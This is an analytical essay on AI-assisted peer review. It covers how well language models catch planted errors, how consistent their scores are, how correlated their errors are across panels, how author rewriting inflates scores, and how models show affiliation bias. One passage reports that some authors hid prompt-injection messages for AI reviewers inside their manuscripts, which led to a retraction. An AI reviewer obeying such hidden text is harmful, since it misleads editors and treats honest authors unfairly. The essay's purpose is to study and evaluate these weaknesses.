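
How good a model's reviews seem may depend as much on who judges them as on which model wrote them. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher than model-written ones on everything except clarity and politeness. Li concedes that authors have a motive to prefer whichever review asks less of them, but authors also know their own paper better than any editor does.

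The reviews also differ in length. Padding reviews raised their ratings in the NeurIPS 2022 experiment, but AAAI's respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long. The CMU team compared three public reviewing tools on 78 papers, and the results show what the extra length consists of. The precision column gives the share of a tool's points that hold up on the benchmark, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

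| Tool | Points per review | Precision | Points that hold up | Points that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | about 4.5 | about 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | about 6.6 | about 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | about 10.7 | about 7.9 |

The same team built the benchmark and the tool with the highest precision, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the trade-off is clear, since the longest reviews contain more than twice as many good points as the shortest but also about eight bad ones. An author who wants help with a draft can skip the bad points, but most journals require authors to answer every point in writing. Li once reviewed a paper for which a model had produced more than 30 bullet points.

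### Papers with planted errors

Researchers can test reviews by planting an error in a finished paper and checking whether the review mentions it. They know what a good reviewer should find, so the result doesn't depend on taste. Several such tests appeared in 2026, and four of them show how widely the results vary.

Biswas and colleagues had a model insert 783 separate faults into 120 papers from the previous year's AAAI conference. The faults were in the categories their system checks, from a weakened story to a wrong equation. They then compared the full system with a single prompt.

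In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted contradictions in submissions to ICLR 2026 and had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. In one example, the abstract gives a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still give 2.25.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, took 200 articles published that year in 20 general-science and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and added one methodological or statistical flaw typical of the field to each. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers.

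| Test | Reviewer | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues, April 2026 | Single prompt | 43% |
| | Full AAAI system, GPT-5 | 64% |
| Alharbi, August 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | 12.1% |
| | The same models, told to cross-check | 22.2% |
| Hamroun, October 2026 | Two proprietary and two open-weight models | 17.0% to 60.5%, depending on the model |
| Litvak, November 2026 | Frontier models and two commercial tools | 30% to 71%, depending on the system |

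The age of the models explains part of the spread. Pixtral-Large dates from November 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, a November 2026 study of how reviews change between model versions, covers twenty models, all newer than GPT-5, which itself came out after those two. Alharbi's results are a fair warning about reviewers who use small, free, older models, but a poor guide to what the best systems could do by the end of 2026. Age doesn't explain all of the spread, though, because Hamroun's four models were all current and the best still found more than three times as many flaws as the worst.

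Detection also depends on how people use the model. In the AAAI test, switching from one prompt to the staged system raised detection by 21 percentage points on the same papers and errors. The gain was largest for faults in the story, where detection rose from 35% to 67%. Alharbi nearly doubled detection with one sentence telling the models to check numbers and figures against each other. Many reviewers who use a model against the rules probably paste in the manuscript and ask for a review, so their results may be closer to the single-prompt figures than to the 64%.

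Models also miss some kinds of error more often than others. Alharbi's models never noticed a reversed trend, such as a sentence claiming that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Giving them the figures made detection worse, and when they had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had never received. Litvak's systems together found 93 of the 100 errors. The other seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An omission is harder to notice than a contradiction because there are no conflicting passages to compare, so a reader has to expect the missing detail.

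A test that counts only the errors found rewards long reviews, since a review that lists every conceivable problem will include the planted ones. Litvak did not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark in astrophysics and machine learning, includes in each field 15 clean copies of papers alongside 45 with errors, and penalizes reviewers for reporting clear mistakes in the clean copies. Models also grade most of these tests. This seems less of a problem than having them judge quality, because the question is only whether the review mentions a known error. In the same benchmark, three models from different companies all agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 such questions.

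It is hard to say how human reviewers would have scored. The conference experiment mentioned earlier, in which one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, suggests that they wouldn't do well. No one knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones in real submissions, either. Li accepts that models are good at spotting errors but thinks such tests have little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, where the argument is usually about whether the experiments support the conclusion.

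### Good advice and unreliable verdicts

Models are much less reliable at judging whether a paper is good enough. Hamroun had the four models review the 200 published articles before planting any flaws in them. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection, although every article had passed review at a leading journal.

Harshness alone is weak evidence that models review badly. In the NeurIPS experiments, a second committee of humans rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted, and human reviewers might be just as harsh on articles from *Cell* if they didn't know where the articles had appeared. The disagreement between models is stronger evidence. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all 200, so an editor could not use its verdicts to tell good papers from bad ones.

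Alharbi's models erred in the other direction. Human reviewers had given clearly rejected papers an average score of 3.4 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. The two models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 8.1, so their scores barely separated the worst papers from the best. Alharbi then had Qwen2.5-VL act as editor, using the full paper and both reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as accepting every paper with an average score of at least 6, which accepts nearly everything when scores are this high.

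Newer models score papers more sensibly. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026), a study of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, found that a single model's scores agree with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's do, but that a panel of models is less informative than its size suggests. Human reviewers agree little with one another, so matching them is a low bar. The papers date from 2021 to 2025, so some models' training data may have included them or news of their success.

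How well a model judges papers seems to depend on the criterion. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o referee papers from two finance conferences in 2024, then tracked which ones the top three finance journals published over the next two years. The model's training data ended before the conferences, and they checked that it could not recall the outcomes. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, even after allowing for the authors' reputation. All of this predictive power came from the model's ratings of correctness and exposition. Its ratings of originality and significance did not predict publication, even when a guide told it to stress importance. The same pattern held for accounting papers and for GPT-5.

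Lu and colleagues conclude that journals can hand the technical check to a model and leave the judgement of contribution to people. However, the conferences had already chosen these papers from a larger pool, presumably in part because they seemed important, so there may have been little difference in importance left for a model to detect. Publication in a top journal also reflects only another set of reviewers' opinions. Still, the result fits the feedback at AAAI, where the most common written complaint about the AI reviews was their weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact.

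A model may find an important problem without recognising that it is important. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, built a system that helps authors before they submit. They tested it on ten ICLR 2026 papers by counting how many of the human reviewers' objections it had anticipated. Repeated independent requests covered 44.9% of the objections. When the system removed duplicates and kept asking for new concerns, coverage rose to 78.7%, but this took five times as much computation.

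Parsa and Rezaei had difficulty cutting the list down. Someone who already knew the human reviews could pick 32 of the 256 concerns and keep all of the coverage, which was 79.3% when weighted by seriousness. Methods that had only the paper to go on kept 40% to 44%. The AAAI system had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its significance stage detected 53% of the planted faults in that category, but only 45% made it into the final review. Models are still poor at identifying which objection counts, which is mostly what an area chair with a dozen papers needs to know.

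### Does a model give the same score twice?

A venue that used a model's scores would also want to know whether a paper would get the same score if the model reviewed it again. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions can give different results.

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested how consistently models score the same paper in a study dated 14 October 2026. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, they had several models review each of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. For GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, the figure was in the low thirties. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100%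 of papers.

Voss treats this as a serious failure, which seems too harsh, because requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. If a model gave its usual score 94.5% of the time on every paper, all ten runs would match for only about 57% of papers (0.945^10 ≈ 0.57). A model whose runs all matched for a percentage of papers in the low thirties would be giving its usual score roughly 89% of the time. Human reviewers have never had to pass this test, since they would remember the paper, and two different humans often disagree by far more than a point. The variation would still matter for papers close to the acceptance threshold, where a single point can decide the outcome.

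Older and smaller models are much less reliable, and small variation in their scores can hide this. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) includes a test in which GPT-4o-mini rated 11,513 papers three times each from their abstracts. Its scores for a given paper typically varied by only about 0.23 points, but it gave almost every paper nearly the same score, so this variation was larger than the differences between papers. As a result, the reliability coefficient, which is 1 if all the variation comes from real differences between papers, was just 0.417.

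This noise makes smaller influences harder to study. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tests whether rewording a paper changes its score, therefore includes ten repeat reviews of each of ten papers to show how much a model's scores vary when nothing has changed.

In the GPT-4o-mini study, averaging up to five runs of the model made its scores steadier. But when an average of at least 6 counted as an accept, agreement with the true outcomes stayed near zero, at a kappa of about 0.05, regardless of the number of runs, because the rejected papers still got passing scores.

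## What is lost when several reviewers rely on similar models?

Running one model several times doesn't remove the mistakes it makes every time. The same problem could arise on a larger scale if three reviewers of one paper each consult a model, or if a conference commissions a panel of models. Even if each review were good enough on its own, the area chair would have fewer independent opinions than reviews.

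### Why a panel needs independent errors

Suppose a reviewer's accept-or-reject verdict is right 70% of the time. If three such reviewers err independently and the majority decides, the panel is right about 78% of the time, and with nine reviewers it is right about 90% of the time. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses to explain why researchers have at least two people screen each paper for a literature review. The theorem only holds if each reviewer is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. If all nine reviewers make the same mistakes, the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as one reviewer.

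Scores work in a similar way. Treat each score as the paper's true quality plus an error, and let ρ be the correlation between two reviewers' errors. If a single reviewer's error has variance σ², the error in the average of n scores has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With fully independent reviewers it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth this effective number of independent reviewers:

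effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) = 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6 independent reviewers. This figure is only an illustration, because it assumes that all the reviewers are equally accurate and that every pair's errors are equally correlated, which is not true of any real panel.

| Reviewers on the panel | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.3 | At ρ = 0.5 |
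|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If reviewers' errors have correlation ρ, adding reviewers can never give a venue the equivalent of more than 1/ρ independent ones. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example in which a jury scores 20 AI models for a leaderboard. Adding judges reduces the inflation in the winner's score, but it cannot remove the part caused by errors the judges share.

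Reviewers' scores can be correlated even when their errors are not, because two good reviewers are responding to the same paper and should score it similarly. Two reviewers may also agree because they share a mistake, so an area chair can't tell from agreement alone whether they are right.

Different models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Sharing a provider or an architecture made this more likely. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed, so a conference can't count on getting independent opinions by using models from several companies.

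### Eight models and fewer than three humans

Yuxiang Wei, Mueller and colleagues tested this directly on peer review in *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (December 2026). They had eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They compared the models' judgements with the recorded human ones at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' replies, the discussion and the area chair's decision.

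One model matched the human reviewers about as well as another human did, but eight models together did only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. If one model is equivalent to one human, the formula above gives a ρ between 0.24 and 0.33. The true value is probably higher, because human reviewers share some errors too, so 2.4 to 3.0 humans are equivalent to fewer perfectly independent reviewers.

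This is a decent result for the models, since three reviewers is a normal panel at these conferences and eight model reviews cost very little. The danger is that an area chair who sees eight reviews in agreement will treat them as eight independent opinions.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), which describes the study in more detail, reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers also tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging the models from conforming. None of the six restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. A model told not to conform can disagree more often without being right more often.

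Nine models also acted as area chairs. For one paper that a conference had rejected, they unanimously recommended acceptance after reading reviews by other models. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference. The nine unanimously disagreed with the real decision on 11.2% of all submissions when they read model reviews and 5.8% when they read human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, though, because the real area chairs had based their decisions on them.

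The same caution applies to the word "error" in the study, which means a departure from human ratings. If all eight models identified a real problem that the humans had missed, the study would count it as a shared error. The comparison of weaknesses is also one-sided, because the main measure does not count valid concerns that only the models raised. Still, the eight reviews together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised, which is a lot, and a ninth similar model would probably recover few of them.

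### Finding errors is different from scoring

The formula applies to averages, but a panel needs only one member to notice an error, so additional model reviews help considerably in finding errors. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, no single system caught more than 71, but the general-purpose models together caught 91. Adding systems beyond the first few brought little further gain.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, six reviewing systems had similar overall detection rates on astrophysics papers but caught different sets of errors. The correlation between the errors caught by any two systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Running one system more than once can also help. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) pooled one to six reviews by the same system and found that the second review brought the largest gain in detecting planted contradictions, with smaller gains from later reviews.

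These tests use errors that a reader can confirm from the paper without trusting the panel's judgement. Pooling also collects false alarms, which someone still has to sort out. Most criticisms in real reviews are harder to check, and the evidence on those is less encouraging.

In their study of *Nature*-family papers, in which 45 scientists judged individual criticisms, Kim and colleagues also measured how often reviewers made the same point. They counted two criticisms as similar only if both found the same fault with the same part of the paper. For example, a request for error bars on a figure and a request for different colours in it would not count. About 21% of the possible pairs of criticisms from two AI reviews were similar, compared with 3% for two human reviews. The difference in review length exaggerates this gap. The AI reviews had at most five criticisms each and the human ones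 averaged nearly nine, and one shared point makes up a larger share of the possible pairs when reviews are short.

One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as a second human did (26%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. Three independent reviewers who each raised 27% would together raise about 61% if all criticisms were equally easy to find, but some are easier to find than others, so the expected figure is somewhat lower. The three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the humans commented on, but they often found different faults there.

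Replacing one human reviewer on a panel with an AI reviewer hardly reduced the variety of criticisms. An AI review and a human review overlapped only slightly more than two human reviews did, a difference within the margin of error. So the first AI reviewer adds about as much variety as another person would, and most of the loss comes with the second and third. This is an argument for something like AAAI's arrangement of one AI review alongside two human ones, but it assumes that the humans aren't also consulting models.

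### Similar wording and similar scores

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers' private use of models makes real reviews more alike. They compared all 75,800 reviews of papers under review at ICLR 2026, 21% of which a text detector had classed as fully generated. They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Reviews classed as generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across different papers, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas.

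The effect was much larger when they had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, against 0.811 for human reviews. When the researchers kept only the weaknesses and questions, the human figure fell to 0.658 and the AI figure only to 0.835. This suggests that the similarity extends beyond summaries of the paper, which any two reviewers would write similarly. The models also reused stock phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas no phrase of similar length appeared in even 1% of the real ICLR reviews.

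Both models were given the same prompt, which must account for some of the effect. Real reviewers use different models and instructions, which may be why the effect was so much weaker in the submitted reviews.

The two models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only at 0.15 with the human reviewers' scores. The models agreed with the human reviewers about as well as those reviewers agreed among themselves. The human scores correlated at 0.14 with one another for the same 60 papers and at 0.18 for the whole conference.

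If each score is a sum of parts, as in Cortes and Lawrence's model, a rough calculation can separate what the two models share with human reviewers from what they share only with each other. Human reviewers have only the paper's visible quality in common, so their correlation of 0.14 to 0.18 measures how much of a human score reflects it. The models' scores correlate with human scores at 0.15, so they must reflect that quality to a similar degree, about 0.12 to 0.16. That leaves roughly 0.33 to 0.37 of the models' 0.49 correlation with each other for something that they share and humans don't, which could be a real feature of the papers that humans overlook or a common bias. The split is crude, because with only 60 papers the 0.49 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Still, most of the agreement between the models doesn't seem to come from the qualities that human reviewers respond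 to.

### Do reviewers now raise the same problems?

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can't show whether two reviews make the same criticism, because they can sound alike but object to different things. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured the criticisms themselves in about 510,000 reviews from three machine-learning conferences and five groups of journals.

A model, GPT-6 Luna, did this in two passes. In the first it read one review and listed each distinct problem, defined as something the authors could answer with one fix or one reply, with a quotation to show where the reviewer raised it. In the second it received only the lists for all the reviews of a paper and grouped the entries that described the same problem in the same part of the paper. Complaints about two different missing baselines, for example, count as two problems. Gusev defines the critique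 overlap of two reviews as

overlap = problems both reviews raise / problems in the shorter list

If one review raises six problems and another raises nine, and they have two in common, the overlap is 2/6, or 33%. Gusev averaged this over every pair of reviews for a paper and then over papers.

At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. These two years are comparable because Gusev collected both sets of reviews during the discussion phase, whereas the earlier figures come from final reviews. Reviews raised no fewer problems in 2027, about 7.3 each, but the third review of a paper added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12. Authors therefore still learn a good deal from a third reviewer, but less than a year before. Overlap also rose in the latest rounds of NeurIPS (8.0% to 9.1%) and ICML (8.4% to 11.6%), where the data consist mostly or entirely of accepted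 papers.

Gusev then used a text detector, MELD, to test whether the rise was linked to language models. Reviewers will all raise the same complaint about a paper with one glaring flaw, so flagged and unflagged reviews have to be compared within the same paper. Among papers with at least two of each, flagged reviews overlapped with each other more than unflagged ones did, by 3.0 percentage points at ICLR in 2024–2025 and by 4.5 points in 2026–2027. A second detector, which flags far fewer reviews, gave gaps of 2.2 and 5.4 points.

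Gusev tested whether the detector just picks out people who write conventional reviews and would have raised common criticisms anyway. He applied it to ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023, almost all from before ChatGPT, and treated the 45% with the highest scores as if they were flagged. These reviews overlapped no more than the others. Their overlap was 3.3 points lower in 2020 and 1.2 points lower over the next two years, and the difference had almost disappeared by 2023.

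Reviews in a model's style may also be easier for another model to match. To test this, Gusev had GPT-6 Luna rewrite pairs of old human reviews without changing their points. Polishing the language raised their overlap by 0.5 points and rewriting from an outline raised it by 0.9, so style explains only part of the gap.

Journals show a similar but weaker pattern. Overlap in 2026 was 5.8 points above the 2019–2023 average at F1000, a group of open-review platforms, and 2.5 points above it at PLOS. Across the five journal groups, flagged pairs overlapped 5.4 points more than unflagged pairs, but the evidence for *BMC Medicine* and the physics publisher SciPost was too weak to rule out a gap of zero. Some open journals let later reviewers read earlier reports, which can produce overlap even when no reviewer uses a model.

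### Why the overlap study doesn't prove cause

As in *The AI Review Lottery*, comparing reviews of the same paper can't separate the effect of a model from the kind of reviewer who uses one. Rushed reviewers, for example, may raise more obvious points even without a model. The pre-ChatGPT check makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the people whose writing resembled a model's in 2021 are not the people who use one now. Detectors also make mistakes. MELD flagged 39.5% of the human reviews that a model had only polished.

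Overlap also rose between reviews that the detector didn't flag, from 10.8% to 14.5% at ICLR. If every pair had risen by that amount, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Gusev attributes the other 5.6 points to pairs with flagged reviews, but stresses that this is an accounting breakdown, not an estimate of what models caused. Some reviewers may take their points from a model and write them up in their own words, which a text detector can't catch. Or something else may have changed, such as the review form. ICLR's 2027 form asks for "critical weaknesses" where the previous year's asked for "weaknesses", which might steer reviewers to the same main problems. But an extra field in the 2023 form raised overlap by only about one point, so a change of form is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

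A model also did all the matching. When three other models repeated the matching on a sample of 510 papers, every comparison went in the same direction, although the overlap varied from 10.9% to 14.8%. No human checked whether the grouped criticisms were the same.

The randomised policies at ICML 2026 could in principle settle the matter, at least for light use of models. But Gusev could not compare the overlap among reviewers under the two policies because the public records don't show which policy each reviewer worked under.

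Some evidence that reviewers use models doesn't depend on a detector. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang found in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) that models take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix, even from beyond page 30, where human reviewers raise almost no concerns. All 200 of the reviews they generated for ICLR 2027 papers criticised something in the appendix. In the reviews that ICLR's reviewers submitted, the share of criticisms about the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. Longer appendices might explain part of this rise. But it was sudden, it matches the pattern in model-generated reviews, and it came in the same year that overlap jumped, so models probably contributed substantially.

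### Is human disagreement just noise?

Greater agreement among reviewers who use similar models could still be a good thing. Human reviewers disagree so much that when two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If much of that disagreement comes from tiredness, haste and mood, reviewers who agree more might be making fewer random mistakes.

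This is a good argument for scores. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* tested how well one person's score predicts the average of a paper's other two reviewers at ICLR 2027. The correlation was 0.25 for the person and between 0.13 and 0.53 for twenty models, 16 of which did better than the person. We would expect this if a model's score contains less random error than a human's. However, the comparison may overstate the models' advantage, because MELD flagged 62.7% of ICLR 2027 reviews, so the "human" average may already reflect a good deal of model opinion.

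Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors vary from person to person and partly cancel out, while models err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel. Averaging does help human panels. *Decision System Engineering* takes a correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers and calculates that two separate panels of three or four should correlate at 0.61 to 0.67. The measured correlation at NeurIPS was 0.55 to 0.59, lower than predicted but far above the 0.34 for two single reviewers.

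Whether it matters more that reviewers' errors cancel out or that each reviewer is accurate depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that human errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1 between reviewers, while model errors have a variance of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.3. With three reviewers, the average score has an error variance of 0.40 for humans and 0.32 for models. With six, it is 0.25 for both, and with ten, it is 0.19 for humans and 0.22 for models. A conference with three reviewers per paper might therefore get more accurate scores from models, even though they share more errors.

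In the best available test against real decisions, human scores matched the outcomes somewhat better than scores from generated reviews. Baumann and colleagues studied the 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both kinds of review. Average human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for scores from generated reviews. Many papers had several human reviews but only one generated review, and among papers with at least two of each, the gap narrowed to 80% against 75%. The area chairs had seen all these scores before deciding, so the test partly measures which reviews they trusted.

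The noise argument is much weaker for criticisms. If reviewers raised different problems because they were careless, many of those problems should turn out not to exist. In the *Nature*-family study, two human reviewers rarely made the same point, yet the scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's top-rated reviewer to be correct, and 79% of those from the lowest-rated. A second reviewer who repeats the first one's points may make a score more reliable, but the authors lose the criticisms that a different reader would have made.

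A shared mistake also lasts longer than a random one. A paper submitted to two or three venues may get ten reviewers in total, and in the example above, independent humans overtake more accurate models in that range. If the reviewers at every venue consult similar models, a good paper that those models undervalue will keep getting the same objection.

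## Can a paper score better without being better?

Before they submit, authors can consult the same models as their reviewers. A model's likely objections may lead them to fix real problems, but they can also change whatever raises its score, whether or not the change improves the paper.

Reviewers can't see a paper's quality directly, so they rely on signals that tend to accompany good work, such as clear prose, confident claims, extra experiments and, if the names are visible, a famous university. These signals help separate good papers from bad ones only while they are easier to produce for people who did the work well, and they stop helping when anyone can produce them easily. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it.

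Authors have always written to please reviewers, but they don't know who their human reviewers will be and wait weeks or months for their opinions. With a model, they can get a score in minutes, as often as they like. Part of the gain from repeated attempts is luck, though. In *Style over Substance?*, repeat scores from GPT-5.5 for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. An author who scored ten equally good versions and kept the best would expect it to score about 0.8 points above average by luck alone, and that advantage would not carry over to the venue's own run. Only changes that raise the model's average score help in the real review.

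### Rewriting a paper without changing the research

Baumann and colleagues tested whether a model could find such changes by itself. They took 60 papers under review at ICLR 2026 and had a model review each one. They gave another model the paper's source file and the review and asked it to rewrite the paper. No human checked the result, and nobody ran a new experiment. The reviewing model then scored the new version. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. They repeated this with four wordings of the request, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), 24 combinations in all.

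Rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination of rewriter and reviewer. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more, whichever model did the reviewing. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits other evidence that models prefer text from their own family.

The 0.45-point increase in the average score was probably only partly deserved. Baumann and colleagues counted words and found that the rewriting models had mostly added hedges such as "may" and emphasis such as "robust". Edits that went further mostly added interpretations that the experiments did not support. A careful reviewer should mark a paper down for those, yet the average score went up. Some of the papers may also have become easier to read, which is a legitimate reason for a higher score, but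 the comparison doesn't include human readers' scores for the two versions.

If every author rewrote their paper this way, nobody would gain much advantage, but the papers would become more alike. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529 on an embedding measure like the one the same team used for reviews. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) cites evidence that models may give more predictable texts higher scores, which would also push authors toward similar writing. Authors who present ideas in unusual ways would have a reason to stop.

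Cosmetic rewriting of this kind breaks no rule, since conferences let authors use models to improve their writing. Some authors have cheated outright by hiding messages to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, a practice that came to light in 2025. Most conferences forbid this and reject papers in which they find it. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an article whose authors had confirmed doing it. Organisers can search a file for hidden text, but a cosmetic rewrite leaves nothing comparable to search for.

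### Confident wording

The rewriting models in that experiment could change anything, so it is hard to say which changes raised the scores. *Style over Substance?* isolates two features of writing style. The researchers took 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four ways. Two versions differed in how confident they sounded. The other two differed in features that linguists associate with native or non-native writers of English, such as range of vocabulary. All four kept the scientific content and stayed grammatical. Six models then reviewed each version without seeing the others.

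The table compares the confident and cautious versions of the same papers. A paper counts as accepted if it scores above 4.5 out of 10.

| Reviewing model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average gain from confidence | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 0.1 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 0.4 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
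| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 0.2 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 0.8 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models preferred the confident version. The last two columns are near zero for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL only because those models scored almost every paper far above the threshold. Gemini's figures are high in both directions mostly because of noise, since its repeat scores vary more than twice as much as GPT-5.5's.

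Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for cautious wording. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, close to the 0.8 in the confident versions and far below the 13.6 in the cautious ones. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Adding hedges to the confident versions also lowered the scores from all three models the researchers tried this on. So an author who hedges about as much as most has little to gain from sounding more confident, but one who qualifies every claim may score much lower.

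The evidence in the paper was the same in the cautious and confident versions, so a reviewer who weighed it would have had little reason to change the verdict. A hedge is arguably part of the content, though. "This may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "this improves accuracy", and a reviewer could reasonably give it less credit. In the researchers' own check of factual consistency, the cautious versions scored a little lower than the others (0.895 against 0.965 for the confident ones, where 1 is perfect), and deleting the hedging and emphasis words closed only part of the gap. Even so, a scoring system that rewards overstatement punishes the authors who describe their results most honestly.

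Native-sounding and non-native-sounding versions scored almost the same, and none of the small differences was statistically significant. To check that the test could detect a preference for native-sounding English, the researchers told three of the models to give style substantial weight, and all three then clearly favoured the native-sounding versions. This is good news for authors who write in a second language, although the test did not cover papers with grammatical errors. Human reviewers may be less fair. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) had scholars rate abstracts with identical content. Ratings seemed lower when the English was non-standard, though the result was statistically inconclusive.

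### Names and universities

A model's score for a paper can also depend on who wrote it, which rewriting can't change. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study which shares five researchers with *Style over Substance?*, gave nine models 252 papers from ICLR 2025 and changed only the author's details. All nine gave the higher score more often when the author came from a highly ranked university. One model's output included the sentence "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Most models also favoured senior authors and those with a long publication record, while the effects of gender were mixed.

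The effect on final scores was modest. In 65% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model, the university made no difference. The preference appeared much more often when the researchers averaged all the scores a model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. They interpret this as a bias that training has masked. But the measure counts a lead of a hundredth of a point as a win, so it shows that the preference is widespread but not that it is strong.

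In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge ten *PNAS* articles from the physical, biological and social sciences, each with invented authors from Harvard or Stanford, or from a less famous public university nearby. With the less famous university, the model's quality scores were about 1% lower when it acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer, and its rate of recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. The model rarely recommended rejecting these already published articles, so the effect on borderline papers could be larger.

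Not every study finds that affiliation affects scores. When Alharbi attached prestigious, obscure or no affiliations to 165 ICLR 2026 submissions, the average scores from Qwen2.5-VL were 7.44, 7.38 and 7.43, and those from Pixtral-Large varied just as little. However, both models gave nearly every paper about a 7 and scored the worst almost as high as the best, so their scores could not have shown much bias. The obscure universities were also fictitious, so the study tested unfamiliar names, not ones with a poor reputation.

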